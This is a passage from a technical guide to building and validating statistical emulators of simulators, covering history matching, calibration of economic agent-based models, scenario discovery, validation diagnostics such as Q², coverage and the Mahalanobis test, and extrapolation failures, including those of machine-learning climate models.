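Waves can stop when the emulator's variance is small compared with the other sources of error, since a better emulator would then rule out little more. If no inputs remain, the simulator can't match the data under the stated errors, and the researcher can ask how large the discrepancy would have to be to allow a match. The Kennedy and O'Hagan method gives a distribution for θ even when the simulator fits badly, so history matching is a useful first step even for someone who wants a full distribution.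 Climate modellers use history matching to narrow the inputs of their simulators.

O'Gara, Kerr and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching*, combined the two steps to calibrate Covasim, which models the spread of COVID-19 among 225,000 simulated people who represent the 2.25 million residents of the Seattle area. An earlier calibration of four of its inputs had taken more than 100,000 runs and nearly 35 days of computing. O'Gara and colleagues ran 50 settings per wave with at least 20 seeds each. After every wave, they checked a grid of 2.56 million settings using emulators that let the noise vary between settings. The share of the grid that survived fell from 7.2% to 5.6%, 2.1% and 0.8%, although part of that drop came from tightening the cut-off for ruling out settings from 3 to 2.5. They then estimated a distribution over the remaining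 settings. The whole process took 5,300 runs.

The analysis assumed no measurement error and no discrepancy, the latter because many runs in the earlier study had fitted the data. Both assumptions shrink the denominator and so rule out more settings. With a realistic allowance for the simulator's faults, the surviving region would have been larger than 0.8%.

### Calibrating two simulated economies

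Economists who build agent-based models of whole economies have the same problem. One of these models, Eurace@Unibi, typically has 1,600 households, 80 firms making consumer goods and 20 banks, and a run takes about 13 minutes of processor time. In *An empirical validation protocol for large-scale agent-based models*, Barde and van der Hoog (2017) calibrated it to monthly unemployment, industrial growth and inflation in 30 OECD countries and the euro area. They varied eight of its 33 inputs, such as the income tax rate and how sensitive shoppers are to prices. They followed Salle and Yıldızoğlu's advice and chose a nearly orthogonal Latin hypercube of 513 settings. They ran each setting with 1,000 seeds, which took 13 years of processor time in total, spread over a computing cluster.

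They then scored every setting against every country's data with the *Markov information criterion*. This method uses the simulated series to estimate how likely each next value is, given the recent past. It then measures how improbable the real series is under those probabilities, so a lower score means a better fit. As a check, they scored simulated series whose true setting they knew. The criterion ranked the right setting first out of 513 in about 65% of cases.

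Barde and van der Hoog then fitted an emulator to the scores for each of the 31 data sets, using stochastic kriging because the scores are noisy. They searched each emulator for low points, which gave 175 new settings, and ran the simulator at those settings. The predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.93.

The search still found very little. The emulators predicted a better score than any of the original 513 settings for 12 of the 31 data sets. In all 12, the best new score was worse than predicted, and only three (Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States) beat the original design. Slovakia and Spain, which were not among the 12, also improved, but all five gains were tiny. Barde and van der Hoog attribute this to noise in the score. Picking the lowest point of an emulator adds to the problem, because it favours settings whose scores the emulator underestimates.

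For some countries, many settings also fitted about equally well. A statistical test could not separate the best 63 settings for Hungary and Italy, though it left only one for Chile and Japan. The same setting fitted best for ten countries, including Germany and the United Kingdom. Its income tax rate is 4%, far below what German or British households pay, and the design allowed no rate above 10%. Barde and van der Hoog interpret the groups of countries as different styles of capitalism, distinguished by short-term or long-term borrowing. But their protocol has no discrepancy term, so a fitted input can compensate for faults elsewhere in the simulator, as β did for friction in O'Hagan's machine.

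This approach needs a new emulator for each country because it emulates the score. In *Bayesian estimation of large-scale simulation models with Gaussian process regression surrogates*, Barde (2024) instead emulated the simulator's behaviour from one quarter to the next. The emulator takes the simulator's 12 unknown inputs and the current values of seven economic series, and predicts the next quarter's values. One run of 200 quarters supplies 199 training examples. A thousand runs gave 199,000, far too many for an ordinary Gaussian process, so Barde used a sparse one with 250 pseudo-inputs.

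The simulator was a model of financial crises by Caiani and colleagues (2016) that averaged 44 minutes a run. The thousand runs took 21 hours on a 36-core machine. To calibrate the model, Barde calculated the likelihood of each parameter setting by multiplying the emulator's probabilities for each quarter of real US data, given the quarter before. The same emulator worked for two data sets, covering 1965 to 2004 and 1997 to 2017.

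The new inputs fitted better than the ones the model's creators had chosen. The overall score, from a later version of the same criterion, fell from 10,096 to 8,110 on the earlier period and from 4,313 to 3,757 on the later one. Most of the improvement came from interest rates and wages. The fit to investment got worse in both periods, and to inflation in the second, because the recalibrated economy fluctuates more widely than the real one did.

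The improvement in fit is well supported, but the stated uncertainty about each input is not. Barde tested the estimates on simulated data, where the true inputs are known. The true values fell near the edges of the estimated distributions too often, so the distributions were too narrow. A test on two standard time-series formulas suggests a reason. When the next value depended only on the current one, the emulator's estimates were about as good as those of a conventional method that needed roughly a thousand times as many runs. When it depended on more of the past, the estimated distributions were often too narrow. An economy's next quarter probably depends on more than the current quarter's seven averages, so the same error is likely there.

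### Scenario discovery

Calibration needs observations, and there are none for events that haven't happened. Researchers can still look for inputs that would lead to an outcome of interest. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Bryant and Lempert, 2010) proposed a method for this called *scenario discovery*. The method defines a scenario as a set of conditions under which a proposed policy fails, and looks for simple boxes that contain most of the failures. A box is a set of limits on a few inputs, such as "g below 1.5 and G above 9".

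They judge a box by two numbers. *Density* is the share of the runs inside the box that have the outcome. *Coverage* is the share of all runs with the outcome that fall inside the box. (In tests of emulators, "coverage" means the share of new runs that fall within the predicted intervals.) They also want the box to limit as few inputs as possible, so that people can understand and discuss it.

Suppose we are interested in waits of more than six years. With the gap G between 2 and 12 and growth g between 1 and 3, these waits occur in 15% of the input space, in a triangle where the gap is large and growth is slow.

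| Box | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| g below 2, G above 6 | 50% | 100% |
| g below 1.7, G above 8 | 86% | 80% |
| g below 1.5, G above 9 | 100% | 50% |
| g below 1.5, any G | 45% | 75% |

The largest box contains every long wait, but half of the waits in it are shorter. The smallest two-input box contains only long waits but misses half of them. No box can do well on both measures because the triangle's boundary, G = 6g, is diagonal and a box's sides are parallel to the axes. The large box is better for early warning of every long wait, and a smaller one is better for explaining clearly how a long wait comes about.

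The usual search algorithm is Friedman and Fisher's *patient rule induction method* (1999). It starts with the whole input space and repeatedly removes a thin slice, often 5% of the remaining runs, from one end of one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest density. In the example, cutting off the lowest values of G removes no long waits and raises the density from 15% to 15.8%. The procedure produces a series of shrinking boxes, and the researcher chooses one. Decision trees can also find boxes, such as the extinction rule in the fox and bandicoot study.

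Scenario discovery can rank inputs differently from a sensitivity analysis. G accounts for more of the variance than g, but g better predicts long waits. The quarter of the input space with g below 1.5 contains 75% of the long waits, while the quarter with G above 9.5 contains 66%. Sobol indices average over the whole space, but long waits are concentrated in one corner of it.

Density is also not a forecast, because it counts the settings in a box as equally likely, which they seldom are. Raising the upper limit of g from 3 to 4 lowers the overall share of long waits from 15% to 10%, although the simulator and the boxes haven't changed.

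An emulator makes the search much easier when each simulator run takes a lot of computing. Out of 100 runs, about 15 would have long waits and seven or eight would fall in the smallest box, too few to place its edges well. An emulator can predict the wait at 100,000 settings across the space. Its errors matter most near the six-year threshold, where a small one can turn a wait of 5.9 years into one of 6.1. A Gaussian process can reduce this problem by giving each setting a probability of exceeding six years instead of a yes or no. The researcher can then use a few remaining simulator runs inside the chosen box to check whether its density is as high as the emulator predicts.

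## Testing an emulator against new runs

Sensitivity analysis, calibration and scenario discovery all carry over the emulator's errors, so a researcher needs to know how large those errors are before relying on the results. The most direct test is to use the emulator to predict *held-out runs*, which are simulator runs not used to fit it, and compare each prediction with the simulator's output.

The three-run emulator of G/g, fitted at G = 12 and g = 1, 2 and 3, gives these results at the two new settings from the worked example:

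| g | Simulator | Emulator | Standard deviation | Standardised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8 | 9.24 | 0.54 | −2.3 |
| 2.5 | 4.8 | 4.08 | 0.54 | +1.3 |

The *standardised error* is the simulator's output minus the emulator's prediction, divided by the emulator's standard deviation. An error of 2.3 standard deviations or more should happen about 2% of the time.

Fifty held-out runs at three hours each take more than six days. The researcher can add them to the fit after the test, whether or not the emulator passes. If it fails, the next test needs new runs.

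The location of the test runs also matters. Fekhari, Iooss and colleagues (2022) point out in *Model predictivity assessment* that a small random test set may fall too close to the fitted runs or leave large areas untested. The emulator tends to be least accurate at test runs far from the fitted ones, so the average error on those runs overstates the emulator's overall error. Fekhari and colleagues correct for this by weighting the test errors unequally.

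### Leave-one-out prediction

A researcher who can't afford new runs can leave out one existing run at a time, as Loeppky and colleagues did. A Gaussian process doesn't need refitting each time if the trend, variance and length-scales stay fixed. In the notation used earlier, the error and variance for run i are

error: [C⁻¹(y − m)]ᵢ / [C⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

variance: σ² / [C⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

For the run at g = 1, the numerator is the 8.318 from the worked example and the denominator is 1.830, so the error is 4.55 years.

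| Run left out | Simulator | Prediction from the other two | Standard deviation | Standardised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1 | 12 | 7.45 | 3.01 | +1.5 |
| g = 2 | 6 | 8.05 | 2.41 | −0.8 |
| g = 3 | 4 | 4.51 | 3.01 | −0.2 |

The emulator passes the leave-one-out test because all three errors are within two standard deviations, but a new run at g = 1.5 shows that it is overconfident. Leaving out one of the three runs creates a wide gap, and the emulator's uncertainty there is suitably large. The test does not cover its much more confident predictions between neighbouring runs.

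Leaving out one run at a time can also suggest that an emulator is inaccurate where it is accurate. In *Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances*, Ginsbourger and Schärer (2021) fitted an emulator to ten evenly spaced points on a curve. Leaving out the point at the right-hand end gave a sizeable error, but the full emulator was accurate there. If runs are clustered, the test may instead be too easy, because the omitted run's close neighbours remain. On a problem of locating a source of contamination, leaving out whole clusters gave a better assessment of the emulator.

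### Error relative to the output's spread

An error of one year is small if waits range from 1 to 100 years and large if they range from 3 to 5. The *predictivity coefficient* puts errors on a common scale:

Q² = 1 − Σ(y − prediction)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where the sums run over the held-out runs and ȳ is their average output. A perfect emulator scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. The score is negative if the emulator does worse than that. For the two held-out runs above, the squared errors add up to 2.06 and the squared departures from the average to 5.12, so Q² is 0.60.

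Many people call Q² "R-squared", but others use that name for the squared correlation between predictions and outputs, which ignores systematic bias. An emulator that always predicts twice the true wait has a squared correlation of 1, but its Q² over the usual ranges of G and g is −3.4.

Q² ignores the emulator's stated uncertainty. An emulator can have a high Q² and intervals that are far too narrow.

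### Coverage

*Coverage* is the share of held-out runs that fall inside the emulator's intervals. With 50 held-out runs, sound 95% intervals should contain 47 or 48 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. That calculation treats the errors as independent, but errors at nearby settings tend to be correlated, so the count can vary more. Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, estimated this variation by drawing simulated outputs from the emulator itself. In one example with 25 test runs, the standard deviation of the count was 1.8, compared with 1.1 for independent errors.

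A test set of 50 runs can reveal only serious overconfidence. If a researcher rejects any emulator with six or more of those runs outside its 95% intervals, and errors are independent, an emulator with accurate intervals would fail 4% of the time. An emulator whose intervals cover only 90% of runs would still pass 62% of the time. *A statistical framework for quantitative spectroscopy of luminous blue stars* (2026) used 400 test runs after finding that coverage estimates from 100 or fewer were noticeably noisier.

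Good coverage alone doesn't make an emulator useful, because wide intervals can cover almost anything. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* compared seven flexible emulators and a plain linear model on artificial data with 12 inputs and 15 outputs. The intervals from all seven flexible emulators contained the true values too rarely. The linear model's intervals didn't have this problem, but its predictions were among the least accurate.

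### Patterns in the standardised errors

Coverage reduces each held-out run to a yes or no. Plotting the standardised errors against each input, and against the predictions, can also show what is wrong. Bastos and O'Hagan link the main patterns to likely causes:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One large error among many ordinary ones | A local problem, which a few extra runs nearby can confirm |
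| Large errors of the same sign in one region | A poor trend |
| Large errors close to fitted runs | Length-scales that are too long |
| Unexpectedly small errors close to fitted runs | Length-scales that are too short |
| Large errors with no pattern | A variance σ² that is too small |
| Errors that spread out as an input changes | A simulator that varies faster in some regions than in others |

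They caution that these causes interact, so the table is only a guide.

### The joint test

Two errors can each look ordinary and still be very unlikely together. The three-run emulator passes through its runs at g = 1, 2 and 3. A smooth curve that rises above the emulator's prediction between the first two runs will probably fall below it between the last two, so the emulator gives its errors at g = 1.5 and g = 2.5 a correlation of −0.876.

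Bastos and O'Hagan's joint test takes these correlations into account. It uses the *Mahalanobis distance*,

D = eᵀ V⁻¹ e

where e is the list of errors on the held-out runs and V is the emulator's table of variances and covariances for them. If the emulator is sound, D should be close to the number of held-out runs. A value far above that suggests overconfidence or the wrong correlations, and a value far below suggests that the emulator's uncertainty is too large.

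The two errors have opposite signs, as their negative correlation suggests, and give D = 7.2, compared with an expected value of 2. If σ² is taken as known, the chance of a value at least that high is about 3%. If the simulator had instead come out one standard deviation above the prediction at both settings, D would have been 16, even though neither error would have looked suspicious on its own.

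Bastos and O'Hagan tried the test on a two-input formula and on a simulator of how plant canopies reflect light:

| Emulator | Held-out runs | Inside 95% intervals | D | Expected D (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, 20 runs | 25 | 23 | 70.4 | 25 (12.4) |
| Formula, 50 runs | 30 | 28 | 51.1 | 30 (10.2) |
| Plant canopy, 150 runs | 100 | 80 | 750 | 100 (18.6) |
| Plant canopy, revised, 200 runs | 50 | 47 | 63.9 | 50 (11.3) |

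The first emulator passed on coverage, and its squared standardised errors added up to 24.4, close to the expected 25. Only the joint test revealed the problem. To find the cause, Bastos and O'Hagan ordered the held-out runs, starting with the one whose prediction was most uncertain and then repeatedly picking the most uncertain run given those already picked. They then measured each error after allowing for the earlier ones. Large errors early in this sequence suggest a wrong variance or behaviour that differs between regions, while large errors late in it suggest wrong length-scales, because by then the emulator should predict the remaining runs well from their neighbours.

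The two large errors came late, both at low values of the first input, where the formula changes quickly. Refitting with the held-out runs and five extra runs shortened that input's length-scale from 0.24 to 0.18.

The canopy emulator failed on both measures because the simulator's behaviour changed when one input passed 700. Bastos and O'Hagan had no access to the simulator's code, so they moved half of the 100 held-out runs into the training set, took logarithms of the output and added a curved trend. The revised emulator passed on the other half. That result is probably a little optimistic, because they had already looked at all 100 runs when they chose the changes.

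An emulator can also fail these tests and be accurate enough for its purpose. With many runs, the emulator's standard deviation might be half a day while its typical error is two days. That makes it badly overconfident, but this hardly matters to someone who needs the answer to the nearest month.

### Common mistakes

A common mistake with random simulators is to split replications of the same setting between fitting and testing. If each setting has five seeds and a random fifth of all runs goes into the test set, more than 99% of the test runs will share a setting with a run used for fitting. An emulator that only memorised the average at each setting would score very well on this test, but might be useless at other settings.

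The solution is to hold out whole settings. Saves and colleagues did this in a 2025 paper, using a model of residential segregation in which agents move away from neighbours unlike themselves. They fitted 16 types of emulator to 50 settings and tested them on 150 others, with five runs at each. When they resampled the data to estimate uncertainty, they kept runs from the same setting together.

TabPFN, the pretrained network, had the smallest typical error. Linear regression ranked eighth on accuracy, but its predicted variances, from conformal prediction, matched its actual errors best. The Gaussian process's squared errors averaged about 23 times its predicted variances.

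An emulator can also have a high R-squared because it predicts well in the easy parts of the input space. Suppose an emulator of G/g captures the separate effects of G and g perfectly but omits their interaction. The interaction accounts for only 6% of the variance, so Q² is 0.94. But at G = 12 and g = 1 the emulator predicts 9.7 years instead of 12, and at G = 2 and g = 3 it predicts a wait of minus five months.

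This emulator never predicts a wait above ten years, although 1% of the input space has one. A test set of 50 random runs has a 60% chance of containing no such wait, so the fault could easily go unnoticed. Gaussian processes can have similar trouble with extreme outputs. *Uncertainty quantification and global sensitivity analysis of seismic fragility curves using kriging* (2022) fitted two Gaussian processes to 500 runs to emulate how strongly a structure responds to earthquakes. Both underestimated the responses above the 90th percentile. A researcher who cares about rare outcomes should place extra test runs where the emulator predicts them, and some just outside that region in case the predicted region is too small.

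Drawing all the test runs from the original design is risky because they will miss the same regions. In the rising five-run design, g always equalled 0.6 + 0.2G. The absurd formula in which faster growth lengthens the wait would fit further runs on that line reasonably well, but one run with a large gap and fast growth would expose the error. The test runs should cover the whole region in which the researcher will use the emulator. If that region extends beyond the fitted runs, reporting results separately for test runs inside and outside their range is useful. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) shows coverage first for test points inside the range of the fitting data, then for a set that also includes points outside it.

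Another mistake is to test levels when the user needs slopes. At g = 1, the three-run emulator predicts the wait exactly. But raising g to 1.1 shortens the wait by 1.1 years in the simulator and only 0.4 years in the emulator. An emulator of an energy model, described in a later section, also predicts levels better than slopes. To test slopes, a researcher can run the simulator in pairs that differ in one input and compare the change in output with the change the emulator predicts. If the simulator is random, using the same seeds for both runs can reduce the noise in that comparison.

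### Testing for the intended use

Some uses of an emulator require a test of the whole analysis that relies on it. *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (2026) recommends checking both the emulator itself and the distribution of inputs inferred with it. The stellar study tested its whole analysis by generating artificial spectra at known settings with the original simulator, then checking whether the emulator-based analysis recovered those settings. For history matching, which rarely reconsiders a discarded setting, *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching* (2026) checked that the emulators ruled out no held-out setting that the simulator itself would have kept.

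The best emulator on general tests may not be the best for a particular task. In *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, a Gaussian process predicted held-out runs best, but projection pursuit regression did best in calibration. The true setting happened to lie where all the emulators were accurate, so the ones with narrower intervals had an advantage. The comparison used only one true setting, so it doesn't show which emulator is better for calibration in general.

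An emulator that replaces one step of a simulation may predict single steps well but drift when its outputs feed into later steps. Simulated populations of language-model agents also have this problem.

### Removing the worst points

Researchers can validate an emulator with many different measures, which can disagree. De Mulder, Molenberghs and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Validation Measures for Gaussian Process Emulation*, compared eight of them on an agent-based model of how family policy affects birth rates. They fitted Gaussian processes to 10,732 settings, divided into 34 clusters, and tested them on 500 more. They then removed the test run with the worst prediction, recalculated every measure, and repeated this until two runs were left. A good measure should improve as the worst predictions are removed.

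They ranked the predictions in two ways, by standardised error and by percentage error. Only two measures improved steadily under both rankings. One was the average size of the standardised errors. The other was the *interval score*, which for a 95% interval is

interval width + 40 × distance by which the output falls outside

so lower scores are better. The squared-exponential emulator's interval at g = 1.5 is 2.13 years wide and misses the true wait by 0.175 years, for a score of 9.1. The Matérn 5/2 version has a slightly worse prediction and an interval 4.6 years wide, but it contains the true wait, so it scores 4.6.

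De Mulder and colleagues removed runs in order of percentage error, largest first, and Q² and the squared correlation got worse over about the first 20 removals. This is probably because percentage errors are largest where the output is small. Removing low outputs reduces the spread in the denominator of Q², so the remaining errors are larger relative to that spread.

The study involved one simulator and one emulator. Its results partly follow from its design, because removing the largest standardised errors is bound to improve the average standardised error. Both measures also improved when the ranking used percentage errors, which is more informative because percentage errors ignore the stated uncertainty. De Mulder and colleagues recommend using the two measures together, because the interval score fell so steeply that it could exaggerate an improvement.

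### What the tests leave out

All of these tests compare the emulator with the simulator, so none of them can detect model discrepancy. In the earlier example of slowing growth, an emulator that matched the simulator's four-year wait would pass every test in this section, although the real wait was eight years. Bastos (2010), in a doctoral thesis, treats validating an emulator and validating a model for the simulator's discrepancy as separate tasks.

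Testing the simulator requires real-world observations that were not used to build or calibrate it. *CALIPER* (2026), on simulators of computer networks for AI, uses separate measurements for calibration and testing, because a close fit to the calibration data shows only that the simulator can reproduce those data.

*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) ranks tests of a simulator by level. The first test is whether simulated outcomes have the right overall distribution, followed by whether they are right within subgroups and for individuals. The highest is whether the simulator reproduces the effect of an intervention measured in a randomised trial or a credible natural experiment. This last test is the most relevant to someone choosing a policy.

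Evidence that simulations of AI development can predict new real-world data is scarce. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates how AI evaluation works, ranks its own evidence below this gold standard because no alternative ecosystem exists to compare with. The builders of a model of AI progress could still partly test it by calibrating it on data up to a certain year and then predicting the following years. Success would support the model's account of recent trends, but would be much weaker evidence about its accuracy for a period in which AI systems do most of the research.

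### What a published emulator should report

- The simulator's version, the input ranges, the design, and the number of runs, including any that crashed.
- The number of held-out settings, how the researchers chose them, and whether all replications of a setting stayed together.
- The typical and largest errors in the output's own units, with Q² and the location of the largest errors.
- Coverage at two or more levels, such as 50% and 95%, with the average width of the intervals and, for a Gaussian process, the joint test.
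- A test of the quantity that readers will use, such as a slope, the chance of a rare outcome or a set of calibrated inputs.
- Any evidence that the simulator matches the real world, or a plain statement that there is none.

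## Extrapolation and abrupt changes in behaviour

An emulator can pass every test in the region its training runs cover and still be badly wrong just outside it. Predicting outside that region is called *extrapolation*. The emulator can also be wrong inside the region if the simulator's output jumps, because scattered runs can easily miss a jump.

The three-run emulator of G/g has G = 12, runs at g = 1, 2 and 3, and a length-scale of 1. At g = 0.5 it predicts a wait of 12.7 years with a standard deviation of 1.5, but the true wait is 24 years, more than seven standard deviations away. At g = 10, which is much further from the runs, it predicts 7.3 years with a standard deviation of 4.1, and the true wait of 1.2 years is only 1.5 standard deviations away.

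### Beyond the three runs

The prediction starts from the average of the runs, 7.33 years, and adds one term for each run. Each term is a fixed number multiplied by the correlation between that run and the new setting:

| New setting | Term from g = 1 | Term from g = 2 | Term from g = 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | +7.34 | −1.89 | −0.04 | 12.7 |
| g = 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7.3 |

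At g = 10 the nearest run is seven length-scales away, and its correlation with the new setting is about 2 in 100 billion. The emulator therefore predicts the average of the runs, and its variance goes back to σ² = 16.56, which gives the standard deviation of 4.1 years. A band of two standard deviations runs from −0.8 to 15.5 years, which includes the true value but is too wide to be useful.

At g = 0.5 the correlation with the run at g = 1 is 0.88, so the variance formula treats the new setting as close to a known one and removes 87% of the uncertainty. But the kernel implies a typical slope of about σ/ℓ, or four years per unit of g, everywhere, while the simulator's true slope at g = 0.5 is 48 years per unit. Below g = 0.59 the emulator wrongly predicts that slower growth shortens the wait. At g = 0.1 it predicts 11.9 years, but the true value is 120.

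The standard deviation describes the spread among the curves that the kernel treats as plausible and that pass through the runs. Changing the kernel changes the spread, as these results for g = 0.5 show:

| Kernel | Length-scale | Prediction | Standard deviation | Distance from the truth, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.5 | 10.3 | 2.7 | 5 |
| Squared exponential | 1 | 12.7 | 1.5 | 8 |
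| Squared exponential | 2 | 15.1 | 0.7 | 13 |
| Matérn 5/2 | 1 | 11.9 | 2.1 | 6 |

All four emulators pass exactly through the runs, but their standard deviations are far too small. The most accurate prediction has the largest error relative to its standard deviation, because that standard deviation is the smallest of the four.

### Getting the form right

The simulator's output follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a line fitted to the logarithms of the three runs exactly predicts its output of 24 years at g = 0.5, 1.2 years at g = 10 and 120 years at g = 0.1. This accuracy depends on the linear trend, because the predictions of a Gaussian process fitted to the same logarithms with a constant trend would return to about 6.6 years far from the runs.

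Suppose the simulator limits growth to 4 orders of magnitude a year, because factories can't make chips any faster. The runs at g = 1, 2 and 3 don't change, and neither would any held-out run between them, but the wait at g = 10 is now three years. The line still predicts 1.2 years, and its estimated uncertainty is zero because it fits the runs exactly. Extrapolation therefore needs a reason to believe that the same formula holds outside the range of the runs, and runs inside that range can't provide one.

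Other emulators continue beyond their runs in different ways:

| Emulator fitted to the three runs | g = 0.5 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Quadratic | 16.5 | 102 |
| Full regression tree | 12 | 4 |
| Straight segments, with the end ones continued | 15 | −10 |
| Straight line in logarithms | 24 | 1.2 |
| *Simulator* | *24* | *1.2* |
| *Simulator with growth capped at 4* | *24* | *3* |

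The quadratic, 2g² − 12g + 22, reaches its minimum at g = 3 and then rises without limit. Beyond the data, a tree keeps predicting the value in its outermost group, which works well if the output levels off and badly if the output keeps changing. How a neural network extrapolates depends on its units. Networks with S-shaped tanh units eventually flatten to a constant that varies with the random starting weights. Many larger networks use units made of straight lines with a bend. These networks eventually continue in a straight line, and could produce the fourth row's wait of minus ten years.

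The usual uncertainty methods for these emulators don't solve the extrapolation problem. Beyond the training runs, every tree in a random forest extends its edge value, so the spread among trees stays the same however far away the new setting is. Conformal intervals rely on new settings coming from the same distribution as the held-back runs.

### Many inputs

With one input, a researcher can easily avoid extrapolating by staying between the lowest and highest runs. This becomes difficult as the number of inputs grows. With 20 inputs, 88% of the input space (1 − 0.9²⁰) has at least one input in the top or bottom 5% of its range. If each input is classed as either high or low, there are about a million combinations, and 200 runs cover at most 0.02% of them.

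Under a common definition, a prediction is interpolation if it lies inside the *convex hull* of the runs and extrapolation if it lies outside. For two inputs, the hull is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around the runs. The hull can be small even with two inputs. The five-run Latin hypercube of G and g from earlier spans most of both ranges, but its hull covers only 36% of the rectangle. It leaves out the corner with a large gap and slow growth, where the waits are longest.

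Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, measured how quickly new points leave the hull as dimensions are added. In one test, they used random projections to reduce images of handwritten digits to 10, 20 or 30 numbers. With 50,000 training images, 83% of new images fell inside the hull with 10 numbers, 12% with 20 and almost none with 30. They also cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull when d is large, unless there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d points. For 50 inputs, this minimum is about 670,000 runs.

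With many inputs, checking whether a new setting lies outside the convex hull of the runs is uninformative. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the check useless when there are more inputs than runs, since almost every new point lies outside. Checking each input's range separately accepts too many settings. With 200 random runs of 20 inputs, 82% of new random settings would pass, although hardly any would lie inside the hull.

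Balestriero and colleagues argue that falling outside the convex hull of the training data is a poor indicator of accuracy, because image classifiers do it almost all the time and still perform very well. The argument partly applies to emulators. If only three of an emulator's 20 inputs affect the output, a setting that is outside the hull only because of the other 17 is no harder to predict. The relevant distance is along the influential inputs, measured in length-scales. But the classifiers' test images came from the same source as their training images, so their success is not evidence that a model can predict well at settings unlike any in its training data.

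### Jumps and kinks

A *tipping point* is a threshold at which a small change in an input moves the simulated system into a different state. Hilton's marriage model and the model of foxes and bandicoots both had one. In the running example, suppose growth doubles once g passes a threshold somewhere between 2 and 3, because AI systems start to speed up research. The three runs now give 12, 6 and 2 years.

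A Gaussian process with the same settings as before predicts a wait of 3.1 years at g = 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The true wait there is 2.4 years if the threshold is at 2.1 and 4.8 years if it is at 2.6. The runs fit both thresholds equally well, and the emulator's prediction matches neither wait.

Finding a single threshold takes few extra runs. A run at 2.5 shows which half of the gap contains the threshold, and three more, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, narrow that interval to about 0.06. With two inputs the threshold is a curve, and with ten it is a nine-dimensional surface, so researchers have to concentrate runs near an estimated boundary and refine the estimate in stages.

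A *treed* Gaussian process splits the input space as a decision tree does and fits a separate Gaussian process in each part. Each part has its own length-scales and variance, so the emulator can be smooth on both sides of a threshold and still jump across it. Some versions average over many possible trees, which widens the uncertainty near a boundary whose location is unclear. Splitting leaves fewer runs for each fit. If a threshold splits 100 runs into 80 and 20, the 20 may be too few to fit a Gaussian process with ten inputs. As in an ordinary decision tree, a diagonal boundary needs many splits. If the simulator reports which state it ended in, the researcher can use that to divide the runs instead.

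A *kink* is a milder problem, in which the output is continuous but its slope changes suddenly. The cap on growth creates one at g = 4. A smooth emulator rounds off the corner, so its errors are largest close to the kink. Many kinks come from lines of code that take a minimum or a maximum, so a researcher with access to the code may find them without running the simulator.

Tipping points that emerge from many interacting parts are harder to find this way. Lawrence's lecture notes, *Emulation*, illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by a few fixed rules. Although the rules are completely known, players were still discovering new moving patterns more than forty years after the game was invented, including the "loafer" in 2013.

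### Atmosphere emulators in warmer climates

The most thorough recent tests of extrapolation involve neural networks that simulate the atmosphere. Many learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and others learn from the output of a climate simulator. In a standard test, researchers raise the sea surface temperature everywhere by 2 or 4 °C and see how the simulated atmosphere responds. In physics-based models, land consistently warms more than the ocean.

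*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight machine-learning climate models from six groups. The groups trained them on data from 1979 to 2014 and ran them to 2024, with observed sea temperatures as an input. Over the historical period, most matched ERA5 more closely than a conventional physics-based model did, though they had the advantage of training on it. Their responses varied much more in runs with sea temperatures raised by 2 K and 4 K. DLESyM and NeuralGCM-HRD, which keeps physical equations for large-scale air movement, came fairly close to the physics-based model. Henn and colleagues left a coarser version of NeuralGCM out of the main comparison because it shares the same simulated atmosphere. Two others warmed but without the extra warming over land. The remaining three, ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5, warmed the air over the ocean too little and cooled the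 land.

The same three models had also underpredicted the warmth of 2015–2024, the years held out from training. At least in this small group, then, a test just beyond the training data gave some indication of how models would perform on a much larger extrapolation. The test did not catch every failure, because the two models that missed the extra land warming had done well on the held-out decade.

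Models of this type drift towards the average of their training data even when predicting the recent past. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, found that two AI weather models predicted land temperatures for the northern winters of 2020–2025 resembling those of 15 to 20 years earlier. In one of them, the hottest 10% of forecasts were 0.91 K too cold on average, while the coldest 10% had almost no bias. ACE2, a climate emulator, was 0.35 K too cold for 1996–2010, although its training data included years before and after that period. The three-run emulator similarly returns to its average at g = 10, but the networks have no formula that makes them do so.

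NeuralGCM's errors grow with the size of the extrapolation. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) ran it for 36 simulated years with warmer seas. Air near the surface warmed by 0.97 K for each degree of sea warming at +2 K, but only 0.75 K at +4 K, where seven physics-based models averaged 1.05 K. Chen and colleagues expected some shortfall because NeuralGCM has no land feedbacks. It also cooled the stratosphere too much, probably because stratospheric cooling accompanied surface warming in its training data. The cooling in those data was mainly caused by rising CO2 and ozone loss, neither of which was an input to the model.

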